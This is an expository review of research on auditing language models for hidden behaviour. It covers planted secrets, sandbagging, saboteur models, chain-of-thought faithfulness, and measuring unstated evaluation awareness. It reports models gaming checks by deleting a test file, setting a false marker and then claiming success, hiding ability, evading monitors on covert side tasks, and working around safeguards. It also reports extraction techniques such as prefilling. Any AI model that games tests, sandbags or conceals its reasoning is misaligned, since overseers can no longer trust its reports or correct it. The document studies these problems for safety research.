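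The best methods used only inputs and outputs. In prefilling, the researcher writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. The researchers also had models write the user's next message, because a model that has learnt to keep a secret in its own replies may not keep it when writing as someone else. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instructions and the user's gender.

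The internal methods included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to a middle layer to show which words that layer makes most likely. They gave the auditor more information than the model's reply alone, but less than prefilling. One reason is that a model can refuse to reveal a secret without representing it at that moment. The internal methods also helped in most settings when the model was answering ordinary questions that drew on the secret. Readings from the model before it had learnt the secret gave almost no help, so the useful information must have come from the training.

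Neither kind of method worked well when the researchers asked directly for the secret word. Prefilling worked better when they asked for the word in another language, which suggests that training had suppressed the English word but not the model's knowledge of the secret. In the experiment by Torrielli and colleagues, natural language autoencoders sometimes named such a secret word. However, the experiment counted token positions rather than correct guesses by an auditor, so it can't show whether the autoencoders would have beaten prefilling.

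Prefilling is a behavioural method, but it requires more control than an ordinary chat window provides. An auditor who can only send messages might therefore fail where one who controls the whole text would succeed, even though neither sees the model's activations. Cywiński and colleagues also acknowledge that a person might have uncovered the secrets through a longer conversation, which makes it hard to show that anyone needed special methods.

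### AuditBench

In a much broader comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. Half of the models learnt the behaviour from examples, and half from 40,000 documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, and for half they used a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

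An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

| Tools in addition to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
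| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best configurations, a second model generated many varied prompts and returned all the results to the auditor. When the auditor had to write its own prompts for the same methods, it did no better than with conversation alone. The variety of the prompts seems to explain the difference.

This complicates the comparison with internal methods. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations) all used the same 50 generic prompts. If a model favours Russia only in policy discussions, its activations on other subjects may contain no sign of this. The internal tools might have done better with similarly varied prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues also completed their study before Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders.

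The internal tools helped most with models that had learnt from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training, the tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse on average than conversation alone. The hardest models to audit had learnt from examples and had the stronger training. No tool of either kind improved on conversation by more than 2.1 points for that group, so behavioural methods that succeed on easier models may not succeed on models that conceal more effectively.

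Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. Using conversation alone, an auditor discovered this in one such model in one of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to eight runs, activation oracles to 14, and prefilling with generated prompts to 15. Other models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. No internal tool helped the auditor discover this, but when the models wrote the user's messages, the users they wrote claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then tested how the models treated people from different companies and found the favouritism.

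The auditor sometimes failed to use helpful information from the internal tools. For example, one model cheated at programming by writing code that passed only the specific tests it would face. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable auditor might have connected these features to the cheating. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have.

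The results of *AuditBench* and the reward-model contest are compatible because the tasks differed. In *AuditBench*, the auditor had to name a behaviour, which behavioural tests are suited to finding. In the contest, the auditor had to discover what connected many behaviours, and internal evidence helped more with that.

### Telling guilty models from innocent ones

An auditor also has to avoid accusing a harmless model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested this with five models, two of which they had trained to hide some of their ability. The investigators relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. They classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two that were hiding ability and suspecting all three that were not. One of those three was a small model with extra layers that did nothing, but the investigators found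 its mistakes suspicious.

Probes for deception would have led to somewhat better predictions, but the investigators didn't trust them enough to rely on them. They had some reason not to, since harmless habits such as overusing double negatives also triggered the probes. When the investigators could also train the models, they got two of the five right. Training a model on a single correct answer was the best way to bring out hidden ability, although it sometimes improved models with no hidden ability too.

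Behavioural evidence can be enough if a model does not try to hide what it is doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues describe a contest with two harmless models and three that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. A human auditor read reports and transcripts from about 2,100 automated tests and correctly classified all five models within two hours. The automated auditor identified only one saboteur by itself, because its summaries left out evidence from individual transcripts. One saboteur wrote that its "actual hidden goal" was to sabotage Anthropic, so an auditor could learn this without reading its activations. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their behaviour.

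### Comparing written reasoning with an internal strategy

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compares the written reasoning of three small models with their activations on three tasks. For each answer, it checks whether the chain of thought shows a particular strategy and whether a probe detects that strategy in the model's activations.

Some questions required two facts, such as "Who is the mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber?" The strategy was to identify the spouse, Justin Bieber, and then his mother. In another task, the researchers added a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, and the strategy was to use the hint. In the last task, the models multiplied two-digit numbers by writing two partial products and adding them. The strategy was to get the answer from the partial products instead of recalling it. The chain of thought and the probe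 disagreed in the following shares of cases:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-fact questions | 49.5% | 43.0% | 54.3% |
| Misleading hints | 31.6% | 19.1% | 31.9% |
| Multiplication | 34.1% | 31.5% | 21.8% |

Hong and colleagues summarise each result with a score that is equivalent to

score = a/(2a + d) + b/(2b + d),

where a is the share of cases in which both the text and the probe indicate the strategy, b is the share in which neither does, and d is the share in which they disagree. Full agreement gives a score of 1, provided that both kinds of agreement occur. For Qwen on misleading hints, a is 3.7%, b is 77.2% and d is 19.1%, so the score is about 0.14 + 0.44, or 0.58. This is much lower than the 81% rate of agreement, because Qwen usually ignored the hint and the text and the probe usually agreed about that. The scores for all models and tasks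 ranged from 0.448 to 0.759.

The reliability of these figures depends on the probes, which were right on 83% to 91% of examples they had not been trained on. An error rate of 9% to 17% could account for much of Qwen's 19.1% disagreement on hints, but not for disagreement of around 50%.

The two-fact questions have a different problem. In most of the disagreements, the model named an intermediate person, right or wrong, whom the probe didn't detect. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model used a shortcut. But the model's activations must have carried the name by the time it wrote "Justin Bieber". Hong and colleagues applied the probe at the end of "Hailey Bieber", which would normally come earlier, so they may have checked too soon. The model could also have used the name after writing it.

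For multiplication, the researchers counted the text as showing the strategy only if the written sum was correct. For example, a model might write partial products of 92 and 230 but add them to get 332 instead of 322. Even if the probe correctly indicated that the model used the partial products, the case would count as a disagreement. This seems to be an arithmetic error rather than a false account of the method. Such cases made up 26.2% of Llama's answers.

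The researchers trained the probes for hints and multiplication on labels from behavioural experiments. They labelled a case as using the hint if adding the hint made the suggested answer sufficiently more likely, and as using the partial products if changing one of them changed the sum to match. In these tasks, the probe is a faster substitute for the behavioural test because it needs only one run of the model, but it can't show that the test was wrong.

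Hong and colleagues also trained the models to make their text and the probe's results agree more closely. The best training method for each model and task improved the score by an average of 25.5%. On two-fact questions and hints, the models mostly changed what they wrote, while on multiplication they changed how they calculated. Rewarding agreement with a probe could teach a model to match the probe's results without becoming more honest, but the gains also appeared with other interpretability tools.

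*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for unfaithfulness in individual chains of thought. In each sentence, the detector picks out the words where the model was uncertain and a different word would have changed what followed. It then traces which internal features contributed to the model's output at those words. It uses these traces to map how the sentences relate to one another, and compares this map with a second one based on the model's average activations for each sentence. The more the maps differ, the more likely the detector is to classify the chain as unfaithful.

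The detector outperformed earlier methods on four sets of examples, but the labels in those sets came from what Shen and colleagues call "observable signals" of unfaithfulness, not from an independent record of the model's computation. The result therefore shows that internal evidence helps predict those labels. If the labels miss unfaithfulness that leaves no observable sign, a detector that correctly finds it would be scored as wrong.

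### Traits that are easier to find because someone planted them

Training a model to have one particular trait may leave traces that ordinary training would not. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations. For an early draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secrets and made internal methods look unrealistically effective on the secret-word models. They later added ten unrelated examples for every secret one.

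Planting a behaviour in a model can also make it easier for behavioural methods to find. The auditor in *AuditBench* had models continue raw text from generated prompts, and identified 86.6% of the behaviours in models that had learnt from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Those models had been trained to produce text about their own hidden behaviour, using 40,000 documents that described it. A model that developed the same behaviour during ordinary training would not have been trained on such documents.

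It is hard to say whether behavioural or internal methods would lose more effectiveness on a natural trait. Probes and autoencoders might miss a trait that is spread thinly through the model, while prompting might fail first if the model were better at concealing the trait. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models with many kinds of training, since nobody knows which of these models best resemble future systems.

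### The missing answer key for deception

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model can at least check whether the model displays it. Strategic deception is much harder to label reliably. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* defines it as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A detector needs examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the paper argues that they don't yet have suitable ones. Behavioural detectors, such as asking a model whether it has just lied, have the same problem.

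Some misleading behaviour is only a reflex, like an opossum playing dead when it feels threatened, and some depends on what the other party will believe, like a poker player's bluff. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the opossum. A detector that worked on this model might fail on one that bluffed, and vice versa. Telling the two apart requires a behavioural test, in which researchers change what the other party seems to believe and see whether the model adapts.

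Models may also be playing a role. In one benchmark, a prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely replied that everything was secure, but it also described its posture and expression, as if writing fiction. Calling this deception assumes that the model was trying to mislead someone.

A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. Gemini may have accepted the claim in the prompt rather than lied about its identity.

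Chains of thought provide clearer labels when a model writes that it intends to mislead. But researchers who use only these labels will count deceptive responses as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intent. As with the probe for suspicion of a test, they also won't know whether the detector responds to the intent itself or only to text about it.

Researchers who plant a false belief in a model and train the model to hide it still have to check that the model acquired the belief. If the belief affects what the model does, they can check by observing its behaviour, as Cywiński and colleagues did with the models that knew the user's gender. But an auditor might then be able to discover the belief the same way. If the belief never affects behaviour, researchers have no independent way to confirm what an internal detector finds.

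Researchers can partly avoid this dilemma by keeping some information from the auditors. In the contest run by Taylor and colleagues, the models that hid their ability performed much better when a prompt contained a password, which the auditors did not have. This improvement proved that the models had the ability, but not that they were trying to mislead anyone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* considers similar password-dependent models more likely to be acting on something like a reflex.

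## What audits of released models have relied on

Auditors who examine a model before its release must judge for themselves when a claim about its reasoning has enough support, because they have no planted trait or other known answer to check it against. Developers publish their findings in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities, faults and safety tests.

Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote that it suspected a test when it faced scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. In October 2025, Anthropic said it expected that the model was also suspicious in runs where it didn't mention this, because the scenarios were all variants of the same three stories (quoted in Willison, 2025). This inference from text alone is sensible, but it gives little idea of how often the model suspected a test. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026,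 Anthropic tried to measure this from the model's activations.

### Measuring suspicion that a model does not state

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations, seven of its conduct and nine of its abilities. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and used a natural language autoencoder to describe the activation at each token in English. A grader then checked every description for signs that Opus had recognised a test. They counted a transcript as positive if at least one of its descriptions showed such signs.

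The grader had to distinguish recognizing a test from describing a task. "This is a safety evaluation context" counted as recognition, but a remark about the format of Indian chemistry exams did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and their grades matched the grader's 97% of the time.

By this measure, Opus showed awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten it never stated any suspicion. Anthropic reports 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% for a test of whether Opus would do damage while writing code.

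One positive description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript, so a grader that wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions at random would flag 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%, of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. Results from ordinary use show that the real error rate was much lower. Only two of 50 internal transcripts (4%) from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Among ordinary users' conversations, the rate was under 1%. But two in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a score just above 5% doesn't mean much, though scores of 16% and 26% are harder to attribute to noise.

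The measure did worst on a blackmail test, in which Opus learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. This was the only evaluation where Opus stated its suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, yet the internal measure found less awareness than the text showed. Sampling explains part of the gap. If suspicion affected only 40 tokens of a 4,000-token response, a random sample of 50 would miss them all about 60% of the time. But the descriptions didn't mention suspicion even right next to where Opus had written it, where the researchers, unusually, had good reason to expect it.

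Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, published three months earlier, had reported very high rates of unstated awareness on the company's blackmail test. That estimate also used 50 random tokens, with a tool Anthropic then called an activation oracle, which wrote similar free-form descriptions. Differences in grading may explain why the rates differ, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues excluded descriptions that only mentioned a task's format. A rate that depends so much on the procedure can't be the rate at which Opus suspected a test. The researchers recommend using the measure only for comparisons, and point out that a score of 20% does not mean the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time.

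Two internal methods can also disagree about the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected partners, reports readings of the activation just before each of the model's replies. In simulated audits, these readings showed awareness of a test in 7.6% of replies, mostly unstated, and were ambiguous in another 9.4%. The figure was roughly 0.3% in about 2,700 replies from ordinary programming work. Anthropic also built a probe for evaluation awareness, but its results correlated only weakly with these readings. The company presented four examples that both methods had flagged. The agreement makes each example more credible, but because the examples were chosen for it, they can't show how reliable either method is.

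### Three checks, and what else could pass them

Nobody can directly observe what Opus believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed how likely the model should have been to suspect it was being tested, and checked whether their measure moved in the same direction.

The comparison with ordinary use was one such check. It included real conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get round the model's safeguards. These conversations made the check harder because they resemble safety tests in subject matter, but measured awareness was low in them too.

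They also steered the model, using the difference between its activations for a prompt stating that it was being tested and those for a matched prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, adding this direction raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it. This shows that the autoencoder can detect the direction, but not that Opus normally represents its suspicions the same way, because the researchers changed the activations at every layer, including the one the autoencoder takes as input. A description might therefore mention testing only because they had added the direction.

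Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. One chemistry question originally listed measurements and four lettered options. In the new version, someone who had just made a compound in the lab gave the same measurements and asked which of the four options it was. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

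A state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looked could pass all three checks. Evaluations tend to look more artificial than real requests, and rewriting them makes them look less artificial. The steering direction might also represent artificiality, since Anthropic's prompt about testing mentioned "a simulated conversation". Some descriptions included the name of the benchmark a problem came from, but a model could identify a problem's source without representing the current prompt as a test.

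Besides naturally worded tests, researchers could use real user requests that read like tests, such as one containing a stilted exam question. If measured awareness stayed low on these requests, the objection would be much weaker.

An auditor may care more about whether the state makes the model behave better under test than about what it represents. Anthropic investigated this by suppressing several directions related to evaluation awareness while other models probed Opus for bad behaviour. Suppressing one of them, the contrast between testing and ordinary conversation, moderately increased misconduct, especially cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Suppressing control directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, had much smaller effects. Something in the testing direction therefore seems to contribute to good behaviour.

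Anthropic offers two interpretations of this. Opus may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test, in which case the tests overstate its safety. Alternatively, Opus may recognise misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, which it would also do in real use. The experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

On the blackmail test and two similar ones, misconduct stayed near zero even under suppression. That is encouraging, but Anthropic measured unstated awareness on the blackmail test and found that it remained fairly high after suppression, so Opus may still have been behaving well because it suspected a test.

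The UK government's AI Security Institute relied entirely on behaviour to study whether models recognise evaluations. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, against about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models and 50% for guessing. Opus was therefore better at recognising tests but less likely to mention them. These results don't show what the model was representing during the other 97.7% of interactions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that asking a model afterwards may lead it to combine clues it hadn't put together at the time, and that the method depends on the model answering honestly.

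### Finding the cause of odd behaviour

Audits have been more convincing when they started with a particular piece of odd behaviour and looked for its cause.

| Behaviour | What raised the hypothesis | What supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian | Descriptions of activations | A sparse autoencoder feature, an edited prompt, faulty training data |
| Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result | Features for deception, which suggested a lie | An attribution graph, which pointed to a different cause |
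| Opus 4.6 kept writing an answer it had calculated to be wrong | Its written reasoning | An attribution graph, descriptions, a wrong answer used in training |
| Mythos Preview put a false marker in a script | The script itself and descriptions of activations | More descriptions of the same kind |
| Mythos Preview deleted a test file | Descriptions of activations | A feature for knowing rule-breaking, but none for graders |

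The Russian case has the best support because its evidence came from different sources. A feature for Russia became active several words before "vodka", in line with the descriptions. In five transcripts where an early version of Opus switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, the descriptions also mentioned the right language long before the switch. They hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages, so the autoencoder's mentions of the language were probably not fabricated. Anyone with the data could also check the faulty training examples without relying on any reading of the activations. An even better test would be to retrain the model without those examples and see whether the odd replies stopped.

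Internal evidence can initially point to the wrong explanation. When Opus reported 491 instead of the rigged tool's 492, Anthropic at first found features for bugs and deception and investigated whether the model was lying on purpose. The attribution graph pointed instead to the answer Opus had worked out in advance. When Anthropic had Opus write the user's next message, Opus produced replies such as "hmm, are you sure?", which is behavioural evidence that it registered the discrepancy.

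Anthropic has given two different accounts of this case. In the system card, the graph supplies the innocent explanation and the descriptions add detail. In the later paper, the descriptions suggest the explanation and the graph confirms it. The descriptions deserve more credit under the second account, because predicting a result is more impressive than agreeing with one already known. A simple behavioural test could help check the explanation. If Opus was reusing its own answer, it should report the tool's result correctly when a sum is too hard to work out in advance.

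The conflict over the wrong answer was visible in the model's own text. Opus repeatedly calculated that a triangle had an area of 24 but then wrote 48, and at one point it suggested that a demon had possessed it. Anthropic used the graph to trace the 48 to a feature that was already active while Opus read the problem. It also found that training had mistakenly rewarded 48.

### Unstated reasoning about a grader

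The Mythos Preview cases concern the model's motives, and the evidence for them is weaker. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros or scripts. It used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Nothing else in the script used this variable. Descriptions of the model's activations referred to a signal for "potential checkers" and a trick to hide what the code was for, but the model wrote nothing about a grader.

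The script alone is strong evidence that something was wrong, because a false marker that does nothing is hard to explain innocently. The descriptions add the claim that the model had an automated grader in mind.

On another task, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is not the same as modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, and included a worry about a penalty for deleting tests. But the instructions had said that most of the model's reward depended on the failing tests, so the autoencoder might have picked up the subject of grading from there. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts about a grader affected what the model did in either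 case, so the evidence supports claims about the content of the model's thoughts better than claims about its motives.

Anthropic looked for a sparse autoencoder feature representing graders in the second case and found none, but suspected that its autoencoder was too small to have learnt one. In the Opus 4.6 audit, it had found a similar absence reassuring. Opus had refused to help disguise safety tests from the models taking them, giving the odd reason that this would undermine the tests, and Anthropic wondered whether this was a cover story. The only concealment features it found active at that point were ones already active on the request, so it concluded that Opus did see the task as harmful. Both conclusions may be right, but if a feature can be missing because the autoencoder is too small, its absence is weak evidence that the model is sincere.

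Even when a feature is active and its label fits, an auditor can wrongly conclude that it drives the model's behavior. In one session, an early version of Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to finish a job and searched the computer's memory for them while a feature for unsafe code was active. When Anthropic strengthened the feature, the model searched less, often because it refused to continue. Weakening the feature also reduced the search, because the model no longer considered that method. The feature seems to have represented both the method and the fact that it was a bad one.

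### Newer models and an unexplained case

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about graders, which the model didn't always state. It also reported, based on its internal analyses, that the model recognised some of its reckless actions as transgressions while carrying them out. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic found significantly more stated evaluation awareness than in earlier models. A rise in such statements doesn't show whether a model suspects tests more often or mentions its suspicions more readily.

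Written reasoning also shows signs of becoming less dependable. Researchers told Claude models to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its written reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. The researchers could tell that the text left something out without measuring the models' internals, because they had assigned the task. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as among the best models the company has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning and completing covert tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

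The September card also reports that in real use, Mythos 5.1 worked around safeguards or started other agents with permission checks turned off in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. Anthropic concluded that it did so to finish users' tasks, not to pursue a goal of its own. That is plausible, but the shutdown experiments showed that the same action can fit several motives until someone changes the situation to tell them apart.

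OpenAI was more reserved about a comparable problem in October 2026, when it disclosed that some of its agents had engaged in misconduct and that it had no satisfying explanation. Records of an agent's actions can show that it broke a rule without showing why, because an innocent cause, such as excessive persistence, may produce the same record as a more worrying one.

### What standard the evidence should meet

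These cases don't settle how much internal evidence to require before deploying a model. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) agree that knowing how a model works is useful, but argue that it should not be the deciding condition for deployment. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, liability and the power to withdraw a licence.

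They propose judging each use of a model on six conditions. Its permitted domain must be clear, someone must be able to check its outputs, and the deployer must monitor it after release. There must also be a named party responsible for it, a way for affected people to appeal, and a plan for withdrawing it. Each condition scores 1 if the deployer meets and documents it and 0 otherwise, and the overall score is

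VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆).

A hospital system that meets every condition except monitoring therefore scores 0, although its average is 5/6. This would matter in practice, since a review that Konrad and colleagues cite found a prospective study of performance after release for only 62 of 692 approved AI medical devices.

This is a standard for permission, and a system could meet it without anyone knowing whether it suspected it was being tested. On deceptive aims, Konrad and colleagues concede that internal inspection is "plausibly the most direct signal", and that it is necessary wherever it is the only reliable one. They add that understanding doesn't guarantee control, citing a clinical study that found a 53-point gap between how well researchers could detect hazards from a model's activations and how well its outputs reflected them. But that study also gives a reason to inspect activations,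 since they contained information about hazards that was often missing from the outputs.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a more sceptical case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They compare language models to the weather, which nobody forecasts by following each molecule. A model's weights may fill terabytes, and they argue that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp will leave out the unusual cases, where much of the danger lies. They also cite disappointing results, such as a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a particular kind of sentence until researchers tried a different set of texts. A months-long analysis of a 70-billion-parameter model found components for one task, but these worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott judge the returns on such research to be "roughly nonexistent".

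Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is strong against the hope of explaining a whole model, but weaker against narrow claims. Researchers didn't need a full account of Opus to discover that it represented Russian long before replying in it. Hendrycks and Hiscott also recommend going beyond behaviour by finding patterns across many neurons and amplifying or suppressing them, much as Anthropic did with evaluation awareness. Natural language autoencoders, which came out a year later, aren't the kind of method they criticise either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the method non-mechanistic because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description.

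### What outsiders can check

Most of this evidence about Claude comes from Anthropic, which sells it. Anthropic has released its training code and autoencoders for several models with public weights, so outsiders can test the method, but they can't apply it to Opus or Mythos. The method also takes a lot of computation. The main stage of training the autoencoder for Google's Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, and each description uses about 500 tokens. Describing every activation at one layer for a 10,000-token transcript would therefore take about 5 million tokens, which helps explain why Anthropic samples 50 activations.

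Someone without access to a model's activations or raw chains of thought can still change a prompt and see whether the answer changes. But they can't tell whether the model mentioned the reason in its raw chain of thought. They also can't find out how many readings a developer looked at before choosing which to publish. Konrad and colleagues want independent reviewers to examine how a developer produced its evidence, as well as the evidence itself. For these audits, that would mean checking the graders, the discarded cases and the readings that turned out to be wrong.

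Early access alone doesn't solve the problem. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days to test an early version of Opus 4.6. It found no sabotage of safety research, but warned that the model might behave differently in real situations because it could recognise tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received two early versions in late January. It saw no serious misconduct, but declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often stated that it was being evaluated. It asked readers not to count its tests as evidence for or against the model's alignment.
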